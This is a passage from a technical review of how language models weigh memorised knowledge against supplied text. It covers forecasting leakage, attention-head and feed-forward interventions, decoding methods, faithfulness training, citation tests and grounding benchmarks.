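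Human forecasters on Metaculus did about equally well on both sets (0.232 and 0.243), which suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, whose training text runs to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, the gap was much smaller and GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead.

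These comparisons rely on the cutoff dates developers publish. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers give these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and that the real cutoff can be a few months later. A model's release date is a safer limit. If some of the later questions had leaked into training, though, Li and colleagues would have underestimated the gap.

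Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal whether it used knowledge from after the cutoff. About 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, but the forecasts were still too good. Some leaks were easy to see, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and mentioned that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession. More often, a model gave sensible-looking arguments for a result it may already have learned in training.

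The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes a model better at ignoring the future. On the questions about dependent events, DeepSeek-R1, which was built to reason at length, succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3. But when Asai and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its success on such questions fell from 51% to 25%. Li and colleagues found a larger gap for reasoning models (0.086) than for the others (0.064).

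The type of question may explain some of this. A model can work out the original date of the Olympics from the four-year cycle, so careful reasoning leads to the right answer. A forecasting question has no such rule, and longer reasoning may only lead the model to recall the outcome. Li and colleagues' comparison also has only three models in the reasoning group, and some models in the other group, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, reason before answering too.

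### What hindsight is worth to a trader

The alternative is a model that was not trained on the later text. Yan and colleagues used their yearly models to estimate how much hindsight inflates the results of a trading strategy. Each day, the strategy buys shares in companies with good headlines and bets against those with bad ones. They measured its success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the returns vary. The ratio was 3.20 when the previous year's model processed each year's headlines, and 3.65, about 14% higher, when the newest model processed all of them.

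They also split the newest model's signal into two parts:

s_new = s_old + (s_new − s_old).

The difference in brackets is what the newest model adds to the older one. A difference one standard deviation larger was associated with a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher. So the difference contains information about the outcome, but 0.264 points overstates what hindsight adds to the whole signal, which was closer to 0.05 points in the earlier comparison of the two signals.

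The inflation varied widely between models. For Kelly and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the Sharpe ratio rose only from 3.37 to 3.52, but for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, it rose from 0.86 to 1.46. A researcher therefore can't correct for hindsight by taking a standard percentage off a result.

Most general models have no version with an earlier cutoff to compare against. For these models, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) proposes estimating how likely each prompt is to have appeared in the training text. If forecasts are more accurate for prompts that probably appeared there, hindsight is likely part of the reason. The paper applies the test to predictions of share prices from headlines and of companies' investment from earnings calls. The test needs no retraining, but it depends on guessing what was in the training text without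 access to it.

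## How stored knowledge and supplied text compete inside a model

Telling a model to use only the textbook, or to forget everything after 2022, doesn't change its weights. The textbook's count of 14 moons and the count of 16 from pretraining can therefore both influence the same prediction. Researchers have looked inside models to find where stored knowledge and supplied text interact, and have built several methods that make models rely more on the text.

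### What attention and feed-forward layers do

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to a token's list x:

x_new = x + a + m

Here a comes from attention and m from a feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

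Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to all the earlier tokens and adds a weighted mix of their information to the current token. Suppose the input is "Neptune has 14 known moons. How many known moons does Neptune have?" A head can put most of its weight on "14" and copy it to the last token, where the model produces the answer.

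A feed-forward network works on one token at a time, so it can't fetch anything from elsewhere in the text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, follow earlier work by Geva and colleagues in treating it as a memory:

FFN(x) = Σⱼ σ(x · kⱼ) vⱼ

Training sets the patterns kⱼ and the lists vⱼ. The function σ turns the match between x and a pattern into a strength, and the network adds each vⱼ in proportion to that strength. If some patterns respond to "Neptune" and "moons" together, their lists might raise the score of "16".

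Attention can carry learned facts as well as the text's answer, so the two sources can't be separated by attributing the text's answer to attention and the learned one to feed-forward layers. By the time a late head attends to "Neptune", earlier feed-forward layers may already have added what the model learned about the planet, and the head can move that information to the end just as it can move "14".

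### Heads for memory and heads for text

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues studied this with two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They supplied a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome", asked for the capital, and switched off parts of the network to see how the prediction changed. Early feed-forward layers had a large effect, and late ones had little or none. In the middle and late layers, attention mattered most.

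They then stopped the last token from attending to particular words. In cases where GPT-2 XL would have answered "Paris", blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking "France" in the false sentence made "Paris" less likely. Late attention apparently gets the learned answer from the country's name and the supplied answer from the false capital's name.

Jin and colleagues found that some attention heads in later layers mainly recall learned knowledge, while others mainly draw on the supplied text. They called these memory heads and context heads. Their method, PH3, removes whichever type is unwanted. On questions about capitals, averaged over eight models, it could raise the share of answers based on learned knowledge from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share based on the supplied text from 50.3% to 88.8%.

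When the input contained both a true and a false sentence, GPT-2 XL gave the learned answer 97.6% of the time. It seemed to copy that answer from the true sentence rather than recall it. This may help explain why a single supporting passage made GPT-4 much more likely to keep its own answer in Xie and colleagues' tests. An answer can therefore come from the supplied text while the model's choice of sentence depends on stored knowledge.

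Later work has corrected the idea that each head has a fixed role. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, identified the four heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, whose removal most increased the probability of a false answer stated in one sentence. With a longer, coherent false passage, removing two of the four instead lowered the probability of the false answer, by 0.13 and 0.17.

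Changing more attention heads doesn't always make the learned answer more likely. In one test, that answer had a probability of 0.03 in the intact network, 0.24 after three heads were changed, and 0.14 after ten were changed. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, so the later heads' roles can change too.

Li and colleagues also built a tiny theoretical transformer in which one head does both jobs. It gives the learned answer if

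exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄,

and otherwise copies from the text. C₁ and C₂ determine how strongly the head attends to the word it could copy and to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ determine how much each then affects the output. Under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training produces such a head, because the same training text rewards both copying and recall.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) examined where in a model the learned answer separates from the supplied one. They converted the lists of numbers at every layer into token scores for 31 models from four families. The two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network, which fits Jin and colleagues' account.

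But how often a model followed the false sentence depended heavily on the prompt. One model followed it 29% of the time, and 93% when 128 tokens about plant cells were placed between the sentence and the question. In another model family, the same kind of filler lowered the rate by up to 39 percentage points. The attention heads that control the outcome in one prompt format may therefore not control it in another.

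Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, uses four example questions to select only the attention heads that help under every type of conflict. It runs the model once to record these heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of those outputs. On five tests of whether a model follows the prompt over its memory, JuICE raised Gemma-2b's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%, while a plain instruction raised it to only 47.4%.

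JuICE roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the network's internals. It can favour either the supplied text or the model's memory, so the owner has to decide beforehand which to trust. When set to favour memory, it raised the share of correct answers given despite a coherent false passage from 0.2% to 73.4%.

### Changing the scores when the model answers

*Context-aware decoding*, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence*, doesn't require finding any heads. For each token of the answer, the software runs the model with and without the text and combines the logits:

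score = (1 + a) × (logit with text) − a × (logit without text)

Subtracting the second term lowers the scores of answers the model would have given anyway. Setting a to 0 gives ordinary decoding. With a = 1, the calculation for an example about the moons of Neptune might go as follows.

| Answer | Logit with text | Logit without text | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (textbook) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
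| 16 (learned) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

Even with the textbook in the input, 16 is more probable than 14 until the adjustment reverses their order. If these were the only two options, the probability of 14 would rise from 38% to 82%. In this example, any value of a above 0.25 is enough to change the answer.

Shi and colleagues used a = 1 on NQ-Swap, a test built from Longpre and colleagues' altered passages. The share of LLaMA 30B's answers that matched the passage rose from 9.6% to 37.7%, so most still didn't match. FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that had already had instruction training, improved only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the unaltered passages, its score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

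In Li and colleagues' comparison, context-aware decoding raised Gemma-2b's average to 51.1%, compared with 66.2% for JuICE. But much of JuICE's lead came from prompts that ask for a proverb with an unusual ending. On NQ-Swap, which is closer to answering from a textbook, context-aware decoding scored 56.9% and JuICE scored 58.4%.

Context-aware decoding also needs two runs of the model for every token and access to the model's full list of scores, which a commercial service may not provide. A more serious problem arises when the text is wrong. If 14 were a misprint, the table would look the same, and the rule would still replace a correct answer with an incorrect one.

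Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show why no fixed setting avoids this. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities without the text and p₁ its probabilities with it. Many decoding methods amount to choosing τ in

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1−τ) · p₁(y)^τ.

At τ = 0 the model answers without using the text, and at τ = 1 it answers normally with the text in its input. Context-aware decoding with a = 1 corresponds to τ = 2. In the example above, 16 scores higher than the textbook's answer at every τ from 0 to 1, so the textbook's answer wins only if τ is above 1. Raising τ above 1 makes the error worse if the text is wrong. It can also make answers too long or cut them short, because the rule changes the score of the token that ends the answer.

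Jiang and colleagues tested cases in which each model's stored knowledge was right and the supplied text was wrong. With existing decoding methods, the models gave the right answer less than 6% of the time. Their own method raised this to between 16% and 33% and did no harm when the text was right. It compares the model's highest token probability with and without the text. If the text raises that probability, the method amplifies the text's influence. Otherwise, it mixes the two sets of probabilities. But a clearly worded false passage can also raise the probability, which may be why the method still fails in most of the cases where the text is wrong.

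### Switching off feed-forward layers

Jeripity Venkata, summarising earlier research, describes two ways a model can depart from the supplied text. The attention heads that copy from the passage can lose information from it as the model writes, or the feed-forward layers can add so much stored knowledge that it overrides the passage. ParamMute targets the feed-forward layers.

Huang and colleagues measured how many of each layer's patterns were active in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small general model from Meta. In roughly layers 20 to 29, more patterns were active for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones. Switching off the most affected layers made unfaithful answers less probable, which suggests these layers help produce them.

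This doesn't fit well with Jin and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward layers hardly matter. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain the disagreement, as may Huang and colleagues' definition of "unfaithful". They collected the answers without showing the model any passage, and labelled an answer unfaithful if it contradicted an accurate passage. Some of the extra activity could therefore reflect wrong memories in general, rather than a model overriding its text.

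ParamMute multiplies the pattern strengths in eight of these layers by a number λ between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0, which switches the feed-forward part of those layers off completely. They then trained the model on about 32,600 questions with passages, using two objectives. One rewards the correct answer when the passage is present. The other applies a penalty of

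max(0, γ − log P(y | q, c) + log P(y | q)),

where y is the correct answer, q the question and c the passage. The penalty disappears once the answer is sufficiently more probable with the passage than without it. Over the course of training, γ rises from 1 to 5, so the required ratio rises from about 3 to about 150.

Their test, CoFaithfulQA, consists of questions on which a model's remembered answer contradicts an accurate passage. Switching off the layers without further training raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 63.4% to 68.6%. Training with all the layers on gave 69.5%, and training with the layers switched off gave the same result. Switching them off during training reduced answers from memory only from 7.0% to 6.2%. With the same training, switching off attention in those layers instead gave 68.4% of answers matching the passage and 6.8% from memory, so the evidence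 that feed-forward layers are the main cause is fairly weak.

Switching off the layers also does some damage. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token. With the passage in the input, switching off the layers raised the perplexity of the correct answer from 7 to 47, and only the training brought it down again, to 1.6. Without a passage, the fully trained model gave the correct answer almost no probability. This would suit an assistant that must never answer from memory, but it would ruin a general one. Switching off ten or more layers also sharply reduced the model's use of the passage.

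### How instruction tuning can weaken the use of text

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that ordinary post-training can make a model rely more on supplied text for a while and then undo much of that improvement, even though many of the training examples come with a text to work from. They trained three models with about 7 billion parameters each on common sets of instructions and tested them during training with passages that contradicted well-known facts.

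On 400 questions about fictional world events, Llama 2 7B's rate of answering from the passage rose from 40% to almost 90%, then gradually fell. Its average over several such tests rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Its average on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving long after the peak, so a developer who watched only those tests would have no reason to stop training.

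Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to the mix of training examples. Some questions, such as one about someone's travel itinerary, require the supplied text. Others come with a text that repeats what the model has already learned, such as an article on Lionel Messi with a question about which country he plays for. Early in training, the itinerary questions have the largest penalties, so training pushes the model to use the text. Once it answers those well, most of the remaining penalty comes from questions like the one about Messi, and the model can reduce it by relying more on memory.

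They proved that this reversal happens in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions, and tested other explanations with Llama 2:

- Removing training examples that mentioned countries or capitals didn't prevent the fall on questions about capitals.
- Keeping only examples that came with a text didn't prevent it either.
- Removing the quarter of those examples that the model could predict best without the text almost eliminated it.

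The last result is good evidence for their explanation and suggests a practical remedy. But such examples are hard to find, because many instruction sets don't separate the text from the question. Training on the filtered set also gave lower scores on the standard tests than training on the full set.

A later comparison gives mixed results. Fouilhé and colleagues measured how often models gave the learned answer when a supplied sentence falsely contradicted it, before and after post-training. The rate fell by 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family. In the Ministral-3 family, it rose by 20.9 points for the versions trained to follow instructions and fell by 5.0 points for those trained to reason. These results are compatible with those of Goyal and colleagues, because a model can lose much of an early gain and still finish above its starting point, as theirs did. Testing for a peak would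 require copies of the models from partway through post-training.

The format of a conversation may also matter. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models were worse at using supplied text when the prompt had the usual chat formatting. They attribute this to a learned bias that gives too little weight to the user's part of the conversation. Examples that depend on the user's text were rare in all three instruction sets they examined. When they marked those examples with a special token during training, the models used the text more in prompts that contained the token.

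Later stages of post-training can change the balance again. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) followed four models through training on example answers, on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. The first stage made the models more likely to use texts that were long, fluent and similar to the question. The later stages strengthened or reduced this preference, depending on the training data. A model with this preference might use an awkwardly written textbook less than a fluent summary.

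### Training a model to prefer the text

A developer can also train directly for faithfulness. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on questions with passages and correct answers. The KAFT method adds altered passages, so that the model has to give answers that contradict its memory. Context-DPO, by Bi and colleagues, instead uses pairs of answers, one that follows the passage and one that comes from memory, and trains the model to make the faithful answer more probable relative to the other.

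A method called DDR uses a reward to choose the pairs. The model answers each question several times, with and without retrieved text. A program scores the answers for accuracy, and the best and worst become the pair. In principle, this can teach a model when to use each source, because a correct answer from memory also receives the reward.

Huang and colleagues applied all of these methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the passage or the model's memory. The CoFaithfulQA columns are averages over that test's six parts. The other columns cover the basic questions in ConFiQA, Bi and colleagues' test with altered passages.

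| Method | CoFaithfulQA: passage | CoFaithfulQA: memory | ConFiQA: passage | ConFiQA: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.4 | 10.9 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Prompt presenting the passage as someone's opinion | 55.6 | 7.9 | 66.2 | 13.7 |
| COIECD (a form of context-aware decoding) | 62.8 | 10.3 | 71.7 | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuning on passages | 67.8 | 6.8 | 78.0 | 5.0 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 6.9 | 82.0 | 5.6 |
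| Context-DPO | 65.6 | 7.0 | 81.8 | 6.2 |
| DDR | 69.5 | 6.9 | 80.7 | 6.1 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 | 81.2 | 3.7 |

Plain fine-tuning produces most of the gain, and the more elaborate training methods add a few points at most. The prompt and the decoding method help a great deal with altered passages but not with real ones. Huang and colleagues ran the other training methods themselves and used their own preference pairs for Context-DPO, so its developers' version might score differently. The CoFaithfulQA questions come from the same collections as the training questions, which favours the trained models.

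The passage is always the right source in both tests, so they can't show whether DDR taught the model to choose between sources, or what happens when the text is wrong or missing. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) covers those cases with Qwen3 models in health, economics, law and psychology. Fine-tuning with more supplied text improved accuracy when a supporting text was available, but generally reduced it when there was no text or when the text contradicted the correct answer.

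Faithfulness training can harm other abilities. When Goyal and colleagues added altered passages to an instruction set, equal to 10% of its original size, the model followed false biographies more often. But it did no better at ending a famous quotation with an unusual word, and its score on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, fell from 76% to 62%. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), training an early chat model on tasks that depend on a text made it more faithful but lowered its scores for following instructions by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop. All of these methods require access to the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

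### Narrowing the path for evidence

*GRIP* (Teng, 2026) restricts the evidence to make the model use it. Teng argues that in ordinary RAG the question dominates the model's internal state, so the evidence adds little. GRIP lets the question through in full but compresses the evidence so much that there is no room to repeat what is already in the question.

The system answers in two steps. In each one, it retrieves ten passages, selects one and extracts a short span, about 11 tokens on average. A separate model checks that the passage supports the span. GRIP then compresses the span to four numbers, adds random noise, and gives the result to the answering model along with the question. The amount of information that can get through is at most

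(d / 2) · log₂(1 + P / σ²),

where d is the number of values, P their average power and σ² the power of the noise. With d = 4 and P and σ² both about 1, this comes to 2 bits, enough to choose between four options. Teng puts it at 2 to 4 bits per step. The words of the span also go into the input, but only after the model has completed that step.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents, GRIP scored 76.5%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary RAG and 69.3% for a version of GRIP that received the spans as normal text. The evidence didn't support 8.6% of GRIP's claims, 31.7% of ordinary RAG's and 28.7% of the normal-text version's. The same checking model selected GRIP's spans and counted unsupported claims, but an independent checker gave a similar figure for GRIP of 10.1%. Replacing the four numbers with those from other questions lowered accuracy by 35 points, so the model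 clearly depends on them.

A few bits can't spell out an unfamiliar name, so they can only help the model choose among answers it can already produce from the question, the earlier text or its weights. When Teng removed the words of the spans and left only the compressed numbers, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by 8.2 points, to about 68%. Many of the remaining correct answers probably came from stored knowledge, since the model had only a few bits of evidence.

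This makes GRIP a doubtful choice for keeping a model to designated texts, even though its answers usually agree with the evidence. Teng acknowledges that the compression can lose rare names and replace them with similar, more common ones. The method also requires retraining the answering model, and Teng tested it only on Llama-3-8B.

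## Testing whether an answer came from the supplied text

Even without an unusual design like GRIP, an answer can agree with the supplied text and still come from stored knowledge. A correct citation doesn't rule this out, because the model may have written the answer from memory and then looked for a passage to cite. The citation still helps the reader check the answer, but it doesn't show that the model would follow the supplied text over its memory when the two differ.

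### Citations added afterwards

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. They call it faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement, which is a stricter test than agreement with the text. A model that answers from memory and then finds a matching document is *post-rationalising*. If it recalls that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that happens to mention this, the citation is correct but not faithful.

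They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer with citations, on real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. After the model answered, they took a short phrase from the answer that had a citation, added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" supports nothing by itself, so the model had no good reason to cite the document it was added to. The model cited that document in 12% of cases when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

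The 55% is hard to interpret, because the model might have cited those documents again anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control run without the planted phrase. For documents the model had already cited, the control rate was 100%, so a high rate with the phrase would not show that the phrase had any effect. In a better test, they planted four words in an uncited passage and checked whether a given claim's citation moved to that passage. It moved for 9 to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

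In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, although the study could have missed a change of less than about 7 percentage points.

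These experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read the article on Ledger and then attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the planted words are in the cartoon summary, citing it could count as following the instruction to use the passages.

Experiments on a model's internal activity support the idea that answering and citing are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short documents such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", each with a question that the document either did or didn't answer. They copied internal activity from one run into another to find out what made the model start a citation. It depended a lot on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's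 internal representation of its answer mattered less than they had expected. Strengthening the relevant parts of the network by 20% produced over 90% of the missing citations and had almost no effect on the answers.

### Changing a fact in the text

A simple first test is to ask the model the question without supplying any text. If it fails after several attempts but answers correctly with the text, the answer very probably came from the text. If it can answer without the text, the test gives little evidence either way, because its answer with the text could have come from either its training or the text.

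Changing a fact in the supplied text gives more information. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date or number that appeared in both a model's answer and its passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked again. If the model repeated the original value, they counted the answer as coming from memory. They then calculated the memorization ratio, as in the earlier studies of conflicting texts. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 35 / (35 + 391), or 8.2%. Across six models, it ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

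The rate also depends on how far the new date is from the true one.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B: answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B: answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Qwen2.5-7B accepted an altered passage that dated the first iPhone to 1967, but it still answered 1037 for the start of the Seljuk Empire when the passages were changed to say 1866. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, even when the model is instructed to follow the text, so small, plausible changes make a fairer test. In about a quarter of all cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the false value, mentioned the one it had learned, and warned that the source might be wrong, which is more useful than giving either value alone.

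The alteration has to cover every place the fact appears. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a passage whose text now said 2029 might still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that took 2016 from the title appeared to be answering from memory. Correcting this reduced the measured rate of answering from memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. In a textbook, the same number might also appear in a caption, a table or a chapter summary.

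Abbas and colleagues' results also show that the closed-book test alone is weak evidence of where an answer came from. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, but when the passages changed, it kept only 29 of those values and followed the text in the other 191 cases.

This test shows whether the model's answer follows the text or its memory when the two conflict, which is probably what the owner of a textbook assistant most wants to know. But even this test doesn't show where the original answer came from. The text and the model's memory matched before the change, so both may have contributed.

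Citations did not help identify answers that came from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to 89 to 100% of those answers, although the altered passages all gave a different value. Abbas and colleagues also tried automatic support checkers, small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The checkers did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the text.

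Abbas and colleagues explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That can't be the reason in this experiment, because none of the passages cited for Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory contained the value in the answer. The checkers missed these contradictions, apparently because they were bad at comparing dates and numbers. The explanation would hold for an unaltered textbook. The page supports the answer about Triton, so even a perfect support checker would pass it, wherever the model got it.

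### Removing the supporting passage

Another test is to delete the passage that contains the answer. If the model still gives the answer and no other passage supports it, the answer must have come from memory or a guess. If the model declines to answer, it is at least staying within the supplied text.

Deleting a passage is less informative when other passages repeat the fact. It also doesn't force the model to choose between the text's answer and a remembered one, as altering the fact does. Abbas and colleagues removed one passage at a time, measured how much each answer's probability fell, and used the drop to guess which answers came from memory. Given one answer from memory and one from the text, this method would correctly identify which came from memory 54 to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

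The best methods, at about 79%, looked only at the disputed date or number. One of these measures how much the passages change the model's probabilities at that point. If v is the value, q the question and C the passages, a simple version is

log p(v | q, C) − log p(v | q).

A small difference suggests that the model had already learned the value. But as the 191 cases show, a model can have learned a value without using it to answer, so the method gives many false alarms. At most 45% of the answers it ranked as most suspicious came from memory.

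Deleting a passage is a better test when the model can't know the answer without it. In an example from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), one passage names Mara Lin as the founder of Cedar Museum and another gives her birthplace. After the researchers removed the second passage, their trained agent replied that the evidence identified the founder but not her birthplace. The agent responded correctly to 92% of edits that only reworded the evidence, but to 69% of edits that changed its meaning.

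### Questions that memory can't answer

Many older tests of RAG contain questions that current models can answer without any documents. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 could answer 50 to 75% of the questions in three such tests from memory. A poor search system can score well on these tests because the model fills in what the search missed.

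Having a model write new questions does not easily solve the problem. Liu and colleagues told a model to use different facts and to make sure the questions needed the accompanying text, but only 0 to 11% of the resulting questions were clean. Another 19 to 39% were answerable without the text, such as one about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*. In the remaining 53 to 70%, the text contradicted an answer that the model gave confidently from memory. In one generated text, the guitarist of a band called The Echoes was Alex Chen, but the model answered Vic Briggs, who played in a real band of that name. This standard is strict, since a coincidence of names is enough to fail a question.

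Their remedy, SeedRG, reuses the structure of existing questions:

1. Software maps the chain of facts that leads to the answer.
2. A model replaces each person, place or other entity with an unfamiliar one of the same type, in the question, the answer and the text.
3. The software checks that the chain still has the same shape.
4. A model tries the new question three times without the text, and the software rejects the question if any attempt is right.

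The table gives the percentage of questions GPT-5 answered correctly before and after the replacement.

| Test | Original, no text | Original, right text | New entities, no text | New entities, right text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0 | 83.8 | 1.4 | 43.2 |
| WikiHop | 62.9 | 82.9 | 11.4 | 57.1 |
| QASC | 75.0 | 93.0 | 14.0 | 85.0 |

The remaining leakage is 1 to 14% for GPT-5 and up to 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this is probably guessing, especially on QASC, which is multiple choice. Each test has only 70 to 100 questions, so 1.4% is a single question.

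Liu and colleagues conclude that the new questions are as hard as the old ones, but the last column makes this doubtful. On HotpotQA, GPT-5's score with the right text fell from 83.8% on the old questions to 43.2% on the new ones. Memory may have inflated the original score, or the replacements may have made some questions confusing or unanswerable. We can't tell which from the shape of the reasoning chain.

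Roig's invented documents similarly prevent the model from answering from memory, because software makes up the facts from the start. A third option is to use documents written after the model's training ended, which keeps the test realistic but works only until newer models have learned the facts.

### Search agents that check their own guesses

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses recent facts to study agents that search the web in many steps. It first examined BrowseComp, an existing test whose questions are meant to need long searches. Six recent models could answer 20 to 45% of those questions without search tools when given four attempts each.

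The researchers then gave the agents a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. A possible reason is that more than half of the agents' queries were based on names or ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had found. When a search returned useful evidence, the agents used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time.

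The researchers conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and then search for confirmation. The query record supports this, but the drop in scores is harder to interpret. Giving up a correct guess for lack of support is a mistake in a quiz, but a textbook assistant should do it, provided it then declines to answer. The scores don't separate agents that declined from those that adopted a wrong answer from a misleading document.

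The new benchmark has 335 human-written questions, each based on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the test was made. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28% and 43%, which was 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. The ranking also changed. GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%, below DeepSeek v3.2, which fell from 51.4% to 37.6%. People solved about 30% of the questions in both tests, so the new questions are probably not much harder in themselves.

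### Checking support in long answers

Altering a date works well for short factual answers but less well for summaries or explanations. For these, researchers usually have other models judge whether the document supports each claim. FACTS Grounding, the strict benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, does this with 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens.

The judge models first reject answers that avoid the request. If someone asks why a company's revenue fell, the answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails, even though the report supports it. The judges then check the remaining answers for unsupported claims. The final score is the average over several judges, partly because models tend to favour their own answers.

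In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues published scores from a second version with improved judges. The table gives some of them next to the same models' scores on difficult closed-book questions. It doesn't include any models from 2026.

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
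| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on closed-book questions but no better on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both scored lower on grounding than their predecessors.

These scores measure whether the document supports an answer, not where the answer came from. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that the documents come from the internet and may have been in the models' training data. They argue that the requests are new and that all the leading models have the same advantage. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but a model could still pass by remembering a fact from training that also appears in the document.

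### Judges with knowledge of their own

The judges also make mistakes. For the first version of the benchmark, Jacovi and colleagues compared the verdicts of three judge models with human labels on about 400 answers. Even with the best prompt for each, the judges accepted 32 to 56% of the answers that people had marked as unsupported, and rejected 5 to 17% of the supported ones.

When a language model judges answers, some of its mistakes come from its own stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark answers that were supposed to follow a passage, and compared its marks with people's on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90 between the people but 0.79 between the people and GPT-4o.

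One of the disagreements involved the passage recommending sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. The question was whether a person can treat toothache at home, and according to the passage the answer was yes. A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Fifty examples are too few to measure this bias, but a judge that has it might also fail "14 moons" and pass "16" when the textbook has 14.

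People can make the same mistake. Three graduate students checked 120 of Abbas and colleagues' cases without seeing the automatic labels. In most of the disagreements, the model had followed the altered passage while objecting to it, and the students labelled the answer as coming from memory.

### A test plan for the textbook assistant

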